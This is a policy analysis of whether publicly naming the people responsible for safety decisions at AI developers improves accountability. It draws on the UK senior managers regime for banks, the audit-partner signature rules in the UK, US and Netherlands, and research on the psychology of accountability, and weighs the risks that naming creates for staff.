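### How the UK identifies responsible bankers

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) for banks in March 2016 and fully extended it to insurers in December 2018. A parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers escaped blame for the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority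 (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. Senior management functions include chief executive, head of finance, head of operations and chair of the risk committee. To fill one of these posts, a firm must satisfy itself that its candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and then ask the regulators for approval. It must also write a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and a map of its overall management structure. The firm must assign some duties, such as making sure the whistleblowing system works, to a specific senior manager so that nobody can later say the job belonged to someone else.

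Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control the part of the business they are responsible for. If they don't, the regulators can take enforcement action against them personally. A manager who took reasonable steps is not in breach, even if the outcome was bad.

The FCA's public register shows who holds an approved function at a firm. The statements of responsibilities go to the regulators, so the public can't see the full division of duties.

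Until April 2026, the regime let a firm have someone cover a senior post without approval for up to 12 weeks in a year, if the vacancy was temporary and reasonably unforeseen. Some firms complained that approvals took longer than that. Since 24 April 2026, firms have had 12 weeks to apply for approval rather than to obtain it, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR* (2026). Birketts' *What the reforms to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime mean* (2026) adds that the candidate may do the job while the application is pending.

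The regulators have three months to decide an application, so an unapproved person could now hold a senior post for almost six months. Most waits should be shorter, since the FCA (2026) reported that in its latest published quarter it decided 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA decided 98%. The new rule is looser, but a firm must still tell the regulators about a replacement within 12 weeks.

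### What did the PRA's evaluation find?

The PRA surveyed a cross-section of 140 banks and insurers in early 2020, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour across the industry, as did 96% of the staff who administered it at their firms. Firms most often reported a positive effect on handovers between senior staff (94%). In an internal survey in 2019, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

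These answers come from a survey in which the PRA asked firms to assess its own policy. The PRA acknowledges the problem and advises caution. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, an article for a finance professionals' institute, that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 regulated institutions. The sample size is probably a smaller problem than firms judging their own conduct, which a larger survey would not have fixed. The PRA chose firms to represent different sizes and types, and 86% of those it approached replied.

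A survey of bank employees gives some independent support. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked staff whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, the mix of people surveyed changed over those years, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Memories of the financial crisis, new pay rules or a change of leadership at a few large banks could also have raised the score.

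The evaluation also reported a drawback, as half the firms said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some blamed uncertainty about how much documentation the regulator expected, which suggests that managers were spending time preparing a defence in case someone questioned them later. Others said that decisions had improved because people paid more attention to their responsibilities.

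Very little enforcement had taken place by the time of the evaluation in December 2020. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016. Sixteen were still open, and one further matter was before a tribunal. The completed cases mostly concerned conduct under the rules that preceded the regime. The count excludes any investigations by the FCA alone.

Firms rarely reported misconduct. They must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, for instance with a formal warning or a pay cut. Over about four and a half years, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 16 such notifications about senior managers, while it supervised about 7,850 senior management functions. Either senior managers seldom broke the rules or firms seldom reported those who did. The PRA called the number modest and planned to remind firms of their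 duty to report.

### Was it the name, the approval or the liability?

The UK introduced public identification, official approval, written responsibilities and personal duties as one package for all banks, so no study could compare banks that had only some of these elements with banks that had them all. The PRA's evaluation does give some evidence about each element, shown in the table.

| Element | Evidence in the PRA's evaluation | Does it require a public name? |
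|---|---|---|
| Written responsibilities | 94% of firms reported better handovers; 79% reported clearer board responsibilities | No, because firms and regulators use them internally |
| Official approval | In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications and withdrew 98 | No |
| Personal liability | 26 people investigated by 2020; half of firms reported more risk aversion | No, though published findings add to the penalty |
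| Public register | No survey result reported on its effect | Yes |

The approval process may have kept some unsuitable people out. The PRA interviews about 5% of candidates and had not formally rejected anyone by 2020, but firms can withdraw an application before the PRA decides. Some of the 98 withdrawals may have been rejections in practice, while others may have been ordinary changes of plan. The evaluation doesn't separate the two.

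Supervisors seem to have benefited most from the written responsibilities. After meetings with a firm, the PRA increasingly asked which senior manager would deal with each risk it had found, so it could go back to that person if nothing happened. The PRA had to know the manager's name for this to work, but the public didn't.

One detail in the evaluation does suggest that publicity can make a useful regulatory power harder to use. The regulators can approve a manager for a limited time, or on conditions such as acquiring a missing skill. The parliamentary commission had wanted them to have this option, but in four and a half years the regulators granted only 24 time-limited approvals and no conditional ones. According to the PRA, one apparent reason is that it must normally publish a notice of such an approval, which makes candidates less willing to accept. People do seem to care what is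 on the public record about them, though a notice of a limited or conditional approval is more embarrassing than an ordinary entry in a register.

The reforms of 2025 and 2026 don't separate the elements either. HM Treasury's consultation *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (July 2025) aimed to reduce the burden on firms without weakening the regime's overall effect. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) divides the reform into a first phase of changes the regulators could make themselves and a second phase that needs new legislation.

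The regulators published the first-phase rules on 22 April 2026. Besides the change to the 12-week rule, the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to statements of responsibilities, references and a directory of certified staff. Most of the changes took effect on 24 April, and others in July and September. CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026) says the second phase would require amendments to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. In April 2026 the FCA expected to consult on its part of that phase later in the year.

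Firms had a good opportunity to argue for scrapping individual responsibility, but the PRA reports that they wanted the regime streamlined without losing its benefits. Their response makes the 2020 survey answers somewhat more believable, though it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the public register.

### What happened when UK audit partners had to sign

Auditing offers a cleaner test than banking because the main change in the rules was a requirement to name the partner who led the audit. That partner already had the job, the training and the professional duties.

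An accounting firm checks a company's financial statements and issues a report on whether they are reliable. One partner, called the engagement partner, leads the work. The UK has required this partner to sign the report in their own name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Before that, reports carried the firm's name.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the audits of UK companies before and after the signature requirement. They also compared the UK companies with matched US companies and with companies in other European countries, to account for anything else affecting audits at the time.

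Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it in company accounts, commonly abnormal accruals. Accruals are the parts of reported profit that differ from cash received or paid, such as an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. Managers can make their results look better by choosing favorable estimates. A careful auditor should resist this, so unusually large accruals suggest a weaker audit.

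In the first year after the signature rule, abnormal accruals fell. Narrowly meeting an earnings threshold can indicate managed profits, and fewer companies did so. Auditors more often issued qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts. Reported earnings also became more informative to investors. Audit fees rose significantly. Carcello and Li concluded that the results were generally consistent with better audits.

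Evidence from the Netherlands makes that result less certain. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) examined a similar rule there, where partners had no tradition of signing. It used the UK as a comparison because the UK has a similar legal and accounting environment but didn't adopt its own rule at the same time. The study found no substantial change on several measures of audit quality. If a personal signature reliably improved audits, Dutch audits should have improved somewhat too.

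The timing of the British rule could explain part of the difference. Its first year fell during a severe recession, when auditors had other reasons to be strict. The US and European comparison groups went through the same recession, which reduces this concern, but it may have affected them differently.

### What happened when US audit partners were named in a form

The US adopted a weaker version after a long dispute. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, suggested that partners sign their reports. Investor groups supported the idea, but the large accounting firms objected that their partners were already accountable and that a signature would increase their legal exposure and therefore the cost of audits. The board settled on Rule 3211, which requires the firm to name the partner in a separate document, Form AP, filed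 within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a securities filing. The rule applies to reports issued from 31 January 2017.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied its first year. Chan Li also co-wrote the UK study. The researchers compared company audits reported between 31 January and 29 June 2017 with the same companies' audits a year earlier. The sample ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure.

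At first, the rule looked partly successful. Abnormal accruals fell, as did a score that estimates the likelihood of misstated accounts, while fees rose. But auditors seemed more likely to give a wrong opinion on companies' internal controls.

A change over one year could have many causes, so the researchers then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group newly affected by a rule with the change in a group that wasn't. If fees rose by 6% in the first group and 5% in the second, for example, the estimated effect of the rule would be one percentage point.

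They used three comparison groups:

- Companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and kept a recording or transcript online. The researchers searched the websites of 1,500 large and medium-sized companies and found 167 that did this in 2016.
- Companies whose audit reports came out between July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just before the rule applied.
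- UK companies, whose partners had been signing since 2009.

With these comparisons, most of the apparent improvement disappeared. Against the first two groups, eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant effect. The ninth showed that companies recognised bad news in their earnings faster relative to good news. The UK comparison covered fewer measures, and none showed a significant effect. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already identified their partners, but the other two comparisons showed no significant increase.

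Cunningham and colleagues checked how large an effect their study could have missed for lack of data. For abnormal accruals, with companies whose partners were already identified as the comparison group, the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The equivalent estimate in the UK study was a fall of 0.041, more than twice the largest fall in the US range, so an improvement that large in the first year of the US rule is unlikely.

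Riskier audits showed signs of improvement. Abnormal accruals fell for clients with weak internal controls or a greater risk of being sued. A partner with more to lose from a failed audit might well respond more to being identified. But the researchers tested many subgroups, and the pattern did not hold across their other measures of quality, so these declines could be due to chance.

### Why did the UK and US results differ?

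In Britain, the audit partner signs the report that investors read, while in the United States the partner's name appears in a form on the regulator's website, possibly weeks later. The PCAOB first proposed requiring a signature, arguing that signing would make partners feel more responsible, as chief executives are meant to when they certify their company's accounts, but it dropped the signature from the final rule. The Dutch rule also required a signature, yet the Dutch study found no substantial change, so the signature can't be the whole explanation.

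American partners may also have been under enough pressure already. They could face private lawsuits and PCAOB sanctions before anyone published their names, and the US is more litigious than the UK, which does not allow class actions. Publishing a partner's name adds less pressure when regulators and courts can already identify that partner. The accounting firms made this argument throughout the dispute. They had an obvious interest in making it, but the first-year results are consistent with it.

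Differences in research methods also explain some of the disagreement. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees both rose significantly in the first year of the US rule, and that audits finished faster. Cunningham and colleagues, who read an earlier version, say the study compared companies with themselves over time and had no separate comparison group. Its findings on quality and fees resemble the results Cunningham and colleagues got before they added a comparison group.

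| Study | Rule | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | UK signature, 2009 | Companies in the US and other European countries | Better audits, higher fees |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch signature | UK companies | No substantial change in quality |
| Burke and colleagues | US form, 2017 | None in the earlier version | Better and faster audits, higher fees |
| Cunningham and colleagues | US form, 2017 | Three groups | Little change in quality; fees up in one comparison |

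The evidence that publishing a partner's name improves audits quickly is therefore weak. The most favourable result from a study with a comparison group comes from one country, and neither the Dutch study nor the more careful US study replicated it.

### Did the names become useful later?

First-year studies can't measure one of the main benefits supporters expected, that investors would learn each partner's track record. The names come without a track record at first, because a misstatement can take two or three years to come to light. Only then can anyone connect it to a partner and look at that partner's other clients.

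Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson tested this in a later study, which they summarise in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). When a company announced errors in its past accounts, they looked at the share prices of other companies that had the same audit partner but hadn't announced any errors. Around the announcement, these companies' returns were on average 0.86 percentage points lower than those of other companies affected by the news, a difference of $8.6 million for a company worth $1 billion.

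The researchers checked that the fall wasn't just a reaction to bad news about the whole industry or the accounting firm. The fall was larger when the errors were more serious. Investors apparently used the partner's name to work out which other accounts might be unreliable, which they could hardly have done from the firm's name alone. Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which made the rule, on the economics of auditing.

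An earlier study had found no significant market reaction when the forms themselves came out. The two results are compatible, because investors may care little about a partner's name until something goes wrong at another of that partner's clients.

*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) found that more financial analysts followed UK companies after the signature rule. It compared them with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had been signing for at least two years. This also suggests that the signature was useful to outsiders, though an increase in analysts doesn't necessarily mean that audits improved.

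Lower share prices and more analysts show that outsiders use the information. This does not establish whether partners do better work because they know outsiders will use it, and the effect on their work may be mixed.

*U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) examined going-concern warnings, in which an auditor says there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business. After the US rule, auditors issued more of these warnings, but more of them were false alarms. Named partners risk public blame if a company collapses without warning. Warning about a company that survives is less likely to make the news, but it can frighten the company's lenders and customers.

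### When does having to justify a decision improve it?

Psychologists have studied this question in experiments, usually by telling some participants they will have to explain their judgement to somebody and leaving others anonymous. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of this research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions.

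People tend to think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they don't know what the audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how they reached the decision rather than in how it turned out.

Other conditions produce worse results. People who know the audience's opinion often move towards it, because doing so takes less thought. People who learn only after committing to a decision that they must explain it tend to look for arguments that they were right. Those judged only on results can become more attached to a failing course of action, because admitting the mistake would mean accepting the blame.

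Auditors work harder when they are more accountable, according to experiments that Carcello and Li cite in a passage reproduced in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*. Cunningham and colleagues cite experimental evidence that greater pressure also makes auditors more conservative about risk and leads them to carry out more procedures, which raises the cost of an audit without necessarily making it more effective. They also discuss the proposal that, above a certain level, more accountability adds little because people already feel accountable enough. American audit partners may have been close to that level.

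The going-concern study fits the defensive pattern. Investors usually learn an audit partner's name after the audit is finished, and take an interest in it when the company fails or corrects its accounts. The partner is then accountable for the outcome to people who haven't seen the evidence available at the time. According to the psychologists, this should encourage self-protection more than careful thought.

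The British banking regime should do better by this standard, because managers know their duties in advance, a well-informed regulator questions them, and the legal test concerns the steps they took. Even so, half the firms in the PRA's survey reported more risk aversion. The experimental results also may not carry over neatly to banking. Most of the experiments involve a single judgement that people explain soon afterwards, whereas a bank executive may wait years, with lawyers involved.

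### Would US securities law reveal a change of safety head?

Unlike the audit rules and the banking register, US securities law has a rule designed to tell investors promptly when someone has left. Listed companies must file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission after certain important events, including changes among directors and senior officers (Item 5.02), generally within four business days.

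The four-day deadline is short compared with the disclosure lags at OpenAI, where Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's exit as Head of Preparedness took about three weeks to become public. If the rule had applied to the company and to his post, his exit would have been public within a week.

It applies to a limited list of people:

| Person | Must the company report a departure? | Must it report an appointment? |
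|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, president, or head of finance, accounting or operations | Yes | Yes |
| Another of the company's highest-paid executive officers | Yes | Not for that reason alone |
| Director | Yes | Yes, unless shareholders elected the director at a meeting |
| Head of safety with none of these positions | No | No |

The list does not include heads of safety, but a company would have to report the departure of one who also held a listed post, sat on the board, or was a "named executive officer" under securities law. At most large companies, the named executive officers are the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executive officers.

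An executive officer must run a major part of the business or help make policy for the whole company, so a large salary alone doesn't qualify someone. A head of safety who reports directly to the chief executive and sets company policy might qualify, but one who reports to a vice president of research probably wouldn't. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, reported to a vice president of research in July 2026, although OpenAI wasn't a listed company.

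Even a head of safety who qualified would also have to be among the best paid. The company identifies its best-paid executives from its most recent filing on executive pay, so a new head of safety may not be counted among them for many months. If that person left within the first year, the company might not have to report their arrival or departure.

If Anthropic completes its planned share sale and Jared Kaplan is one of its named executive officers, it will have to report his departure under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. But it probably wouldn't have to file a report under that item if he passed the role of Responsible Scaling Officer to a colleague and stayed on as chief science officer, because he would still hold the position that made him an executive officer.

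The rule would reveal more about the board. When a company reports a new director, it must include any committees the director is expected to join. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations or policies, and an executive officer knows about it, the company must describe the disagreement. If a director resigned over the release of a dangerous model, the company would therefore find it hard to claim that the director left to make time for other work. The duty to describe a disagreement covers only directors. If an executive officer on the list left for the same reason, the company would have to report the departure and its date but not the dispute. It would not have to report the departure of a safety manager outside the list.

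## Would naming officeholders make AI developers more accountable?

Publishing the names of the people with safety decision authority would make AI developers easier to question and help outsiders notice empty posts and conflicts of interest. Whether it would lead to safer decisions is unknown. Studies of auditors found little consistent improvement from naming alone, and no comparable study of AI developers was found.

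The argument for naming has four premises:

- Outsiders can question the named person.
- That person has the authority to make the decision.
- Somebody can impose a consequence if the person decides badly.
- The person expects this before deciding, and so takes more care.

This is a reconstruction, and supporters of naming might put the argument differently. Naming improves decisions only if all four premises hold, but a name can still be useful when only some of them do. For example, a safety officer with no power over releases can tell a reporter what advice the company received.

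### Kaplan's interview with TIME

In February 2026, Jared Kaplan, the last person Anthropic publicly named as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), answered questions from TIME magazine about why the company had dropped its commitment to pause.

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. As GovAI explains, this implied a pause if the necessary protections weren't ready. A footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards, but many people seem to have thought the commitment was binding. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because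 doing so would trigger very burdensome protections or a pause.

Anthropic put Kaplan forward, so the public got its answer from someone who had probably helped make the decision. If he was still RSO, he and the CEO were the two people responsible for proposing changes to the policy.

Nine months earlier, an unnamed spokesperson had spoken for the company about a different commitment. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of protections, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing everything it had promised about the fourth. The spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. After publication, Anthropic contacted Obsolete again to say that its current policy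 defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. The newsletter replied that the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning.

Reporters can therefore get answers, and even a follow-up, from an unnamed spokesperson. But they can't go back to that person a year later and ask why the answer has changed, as they can with Kaplan. TIME had also quoted him in May 2025, on the possibility that Claude Opus 4 could help someone make a more dangerous flu virus.

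No public statement was found that the February interview changed the policy. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic stated more clearly that it was free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so. It said readers had pointed out unclear wording in version 3.0, which they could do without knowing who the RSO was. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

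The interview is also an imperfect test of naming the RSO, because reporters would want to speak to Anthropic's chief science officer whether or not he had a formal safety role. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 and explained the reasoning in a detailed blog post. We found no public statement that Karnofsky holds a role defined in the framework.

A company can refuse to answer questions even when the officeholder's name is public. OpenAI's spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked in April 2025 about Sam Altman's departure from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a departure OpenAI had announced months before. The Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its prospectus in October 2026 for *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and the company declined to answer because of the quiet period that regulators impose around a share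 sale.

### Would the named person be the one who decides?

At OpenAI, naming the chair of the Safety Advisory Group would identify an adviser. The CEO could override the group under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, as *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explained. Under version 2, OpenAI still sends all of the group's recommendations to its leadership "for final decision-making", and leadership can reject them.

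If OpenAI had published the chair's name before it released Astra, a reporter could have asked the chair what the group recommended and whether leadership followed the advice. But if the chair had recommended a delay and been overruled, the chair would have been answering for leadership's decision.

OpenAI did make two named safety leaders available to reporters at the time. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, a syndicated report, quotes Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain from a conference call on 1 September 2026. Glaese said the extra security measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Jain described training the model to recognise the limits of a task. The report says Jain oversees safety at OpenAI, and it appeared two weeks after the August statement that called her head of safety.

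Both women could evidently answer technical questions about Astra. But under version 2, the decision to release it belonged to Altman or his designate, and neither woman is publicly known to have been his designate.

Naming the RSO at Anthropic would identify someone who shares decision authority with the CEO. Anthropic doesn't say in its approval procedure what happens if the two disagree. The wording suggests that both must agree, which would give the RSO a veto, but this is an inference. A reporter who knew the RSO's name could ask them how disagreements are resolved.

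### Who could impose a consequence?

OpenAI had no publicly known Head of Preparedness for about ten months in 2025 and early 2026. No public statement was found that a regulator, OpenAI's board or anyone else penalised the company or its executives for this.

This is weak evidence that developers can leave safety posts empty without consequence. OpenAI's framework gave the post no duties, so leaving it empty broke no promise in the framework. The board may also have dealt with the matter privately. For most of those months, there was little law to enforce. Obsolete wrote in April 2025 that US developers could violate their voluntary commitments "without real consequence". That changed only partly when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

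OpenAI has since departed from its framework in another way. In version 2, it wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It placed Astra at that level in September 2026, and no newer version was found as of December. No public statement was found that anyone at the company faced a consequence for the delay.

Anthropic's last publicly named RSO belongs to the group that controls the company. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote a single special share, which gives them control of key matters, including the election of some directors. The Los Angeles Times concluded that public shareholders would have "zero voice". This is a slight exaggeration, since ordinary shares carry one vote each, but the founders can outvote everyone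 else on those matters.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to check the founders. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If Kaplan is still RSO, his fellow founders would have a large say in whether he faced consequences for approving a dangerous model. This is an inference from the voting rules, and nothing found suggests that the founders have shielded anyone.

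Outsiders with no formal power can also damage a reputation. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it dropped the pause. Most of that damage probably fell on the company. Naming the people responsible could shift more of it onto them, which would matter to an executive who might want a job elsewhere or need the public to believe the next promise. No evidence was found that Kaplan suffered in this way.

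### Do officeholders decide differently when the public knows their names?

We found no evidence that anyone at an AI developer has changed a safety decision because they expected the public to know who had made it. The argument for naming officeholders depends heavily on the premise that some would.

Kaplan had spoken to TIME about dangerous capabilities in 2025, so he could probably expect questions if Anthropic weakened its policy. Anthropic dropped the commitment anyway. The prospect of questions may still have led the company to explain itself more fully, and GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. But Anthropic might have published the same explanation even if nobody outside the company had known Kaplan's name.

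Naming officeholders could also do harm. In psychological experiments, people who expect to be judged only on results often become defensive. An executive who expects public blame might delay a safe model or commission tests mainly to defend the decision later. There is no evidence from AI developers on this either.

### Other uses of a name

Publishing an officeholder's name can be useful even if it never changes a decision, for example by helping outsiders spot vacancies. Anyone can notice when the named person takes a job elsewhere or updates an online profile, as Joaquin Quiñonero Candela did when he left OpenAI's Preparedness team. Developers that name people will therefore appear to have more turnover than those that don't, but people who track turnover can correct for that.

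Names also let outsiders check for conflicts of interest. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, and from being related to, living with or in a romantic relationship with anyone there. The same rules apply to anyone above the reviewers in their own organisation's reporting chain. These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't check whether reviewers meet them without knowing who the reviewers are.

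The RSO's interests matter too. If Anthropic had never publicly named Kaplan as RSO, outsiders could not ask whether his other roles at the company conflict with that post.

Finally, employees need to know whom to approach. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets staff make informal enquiries before deciding whether to report.

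A company can tell its employees who makes safety decisions without publishing the names, but that doesn't always seem to happen. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that it was never clear who was working on the company's safety promises. Publishing the names would mainly help people who can't look them up internally, such as former employees, contractors and outside researchers who find a flaw.

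### Threats against staff

The most serious objection to naming people is that it could put them in danger. There is good evidence of threats. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* described several incidents, partly from police records:

- On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house. A Texas man has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. Police found a manifesto that called for killing the chief executives of AI companies.
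- Five days later, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. He carried an envelope marked with the name of a top executive, who he said was going to be killed.
- Also in April, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. He said he had no actual desire to hurt anyone.
- In June, a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund from Anthropic wrote that he would come to its office with a pistol.

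Liferaft, a company that monitors threats for large corporations, told The Wall Street Journal that digital threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. Liferaft has an interest in the figure because it sells protection, but the police records also suggest a rise. For 2025, the newspaper gives no incidents at AI developers, but it reports that 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on protecting executives, up from 26.8% in 2021.

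None of the four incidents appears to have depended on somebody's safety role being public. Altman is famous, two of the threats targeted Anthropic's staff or office in general, and the envelope bore the name of a top executive. Anthropic also seems to protect its best-known people already. One of its security employees wrote online that his job had grown from guarding CEO Dario Amodei to supporting the founders, other senior executives and their families. That presumably includes Kaplan, a co-founder.

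The objection is much stronger for people who are not already public figures. A mid-level researcher on OpenAI's SAG probably has no bodyguard, and publishing that researcher's name beside an unpopular release could attract people like those who write to Anthropic about pistols. AI companies already discourage ordinary staff from wearing the company logo. Developers could reasonably name the executives who decide and the chairs of the groups that advise them, but not the staff who run the tests.

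Under its policy, Anthropic may redact material from the Risk Reports it publishes to protect individuals' privacy, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. It could do the same if it withheld officeholders' names.

### Spies and lobbyists

A list of the people who approve models could also help a foreign intelligence service. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relayed a Financial Times investigation into how AI companies are responding to spying. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that states or competitors might pressure employees.

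A government that sends fake job applicants could probably work out on its own who chairs a safety committee, since several of the relevant names are already on LinkedIn or in the press. Spies may also care more about people with access to a model's code than about those who approve its release, although someone who wanted to delay a rival's launch might be interested in the approver. These claims about what governments and spies might do are inferences, and we found no documented case of a foreign service approaching someone because a developer had named them in a safety role.

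Lobbyists have fewer ways to find out who makes safety decisions, so a public list would help them more. A customer eager for a new model, or a campaign group opposed to it, would know whom to lobby. The developer could reduce the problem by requiring officeholders to record such contacts, as some governments do for ministers. We found no evidence of lobbyists targeting a named safety officer at an AI developer.

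### Would naming create scapegoats or put off recruits?

A company could name a safety officer and then blame that person when something went wrong. This risk is greatest when the named person only advises and someone else decides. If OpenAI published only the name of the SAG's chair, the public would probably blame the chair for a bad release, even if the chair had argued against it.

Developers could address this by also naming whoever makes the final decision and keeping a record of what the adviser recommended. An overruled SAG chair could then point to OpenAI's internal record of the group's advice, if the company released it. A fair standard of blame, like the "reasonable steps" test in British banking, would also help.

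The threat of blame might also make these jobs harder to fill. In the only relevant case found at an AI developer, OpenAI filled the much-publicised post of Head of Preparedness 38 days after Altman announced the search, which suggests that publicity alone doesn't put everyone off.

But that job paid very well and came with no power to stop a release. A job that paid less and included that power might attract fewer people.

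### Figureheads and group decisions

A developer could satisfy a naming rule by publishing the name of a respected researcher while someone else made the decisions. Outsiders would then question the wrong person, and might be worse off than if no name had been published.

The best protection is to publish the person's powers next to the name. If a company wrote that its head of safety had approved a release, and a leaked memo later showed that the chief executive had approved it over her objection, the company would have made a false statement. It would not run that risk if it wrote only that "we" approved the release. A vague title such as "safety lead" could easily be misunderstood even with a name attached.

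Sometimes no single person decides. When Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report, about a dozen people take part, and each can reasonably say that the others agreed.

OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026 raised a similar problem. The Next Web argued that under the old arrangement the public could point to the Preparedness team afterwards, but the new one left the judgement to senior people whom OpenAI had not identified. It also presented the case for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that specialists who work beside the engineers may notice more.

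If responsibility really is divided, naming one head of safety would misrepresent it. OpenAI could instead name the leader for each kind of risk. If a committee makes the decisions, the company could list all its members, as courts do when several judges decide a case. It need not publish how each member voted, since doing so might discourage dissent. The list wouldn't tell outsiders who was most responsible, but they would know whom to ask.

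### Four narrower designs

A developer or lawmaker who finds full publication too risky could choose a narrower design. The risks described in the table are inferences, since no developer was found to have adopted any of these designs as a standing rule.

| Design | What the public learns | What stays hidden | Main risk | Nearest proposal or precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only the chair of a review group | Who leads the group | The other members and the person who decides | An adviser takes the blame | Google DeepMind named the leaders of two councils in 2025 |
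| Tell a regulator in confidence | Nothing directly | All the names | Nobody outside can tell whether the regulator acts | British banks give regulators their managers' statements of responsibilities |
| Announce when a post is vacant | That nobody holds the post, and since when | Who takes over | Developers rename or merge posts to avoid a notice | US listed companies must report when certain executives leave |
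| Put a named signature on each release | Who approved the model | What the advisers recommended | The signer becomes a target or grows defensive | UK and Dutch audit partners sign their reports; GovAI's commentary suggests board approval for some models |

No public statement was found from an AI developer for or against any of the four.

Naming only the chair would take little effort. Anthropic announced its change of RSO in a single sentence in October 2024, and OpenAI could publish a similar sentence about the SAG's chair at the end of each one-year term. The public would then have known in September 2026 who led the group that advised on Astra, but not whether Altman made the decision himself.

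Naming officeholders confidentially to a regulator would avoid most of the danger to staff. The regulator could see that a post had been empty for six months, or that the person monitoring risk also ran research, and could call someone about it. British banking supervisors already follow up like this, and the Seoul commitments provide for sharing withheld details with governments. But the public would have to trust the regulator to notice problems and take them seriously.

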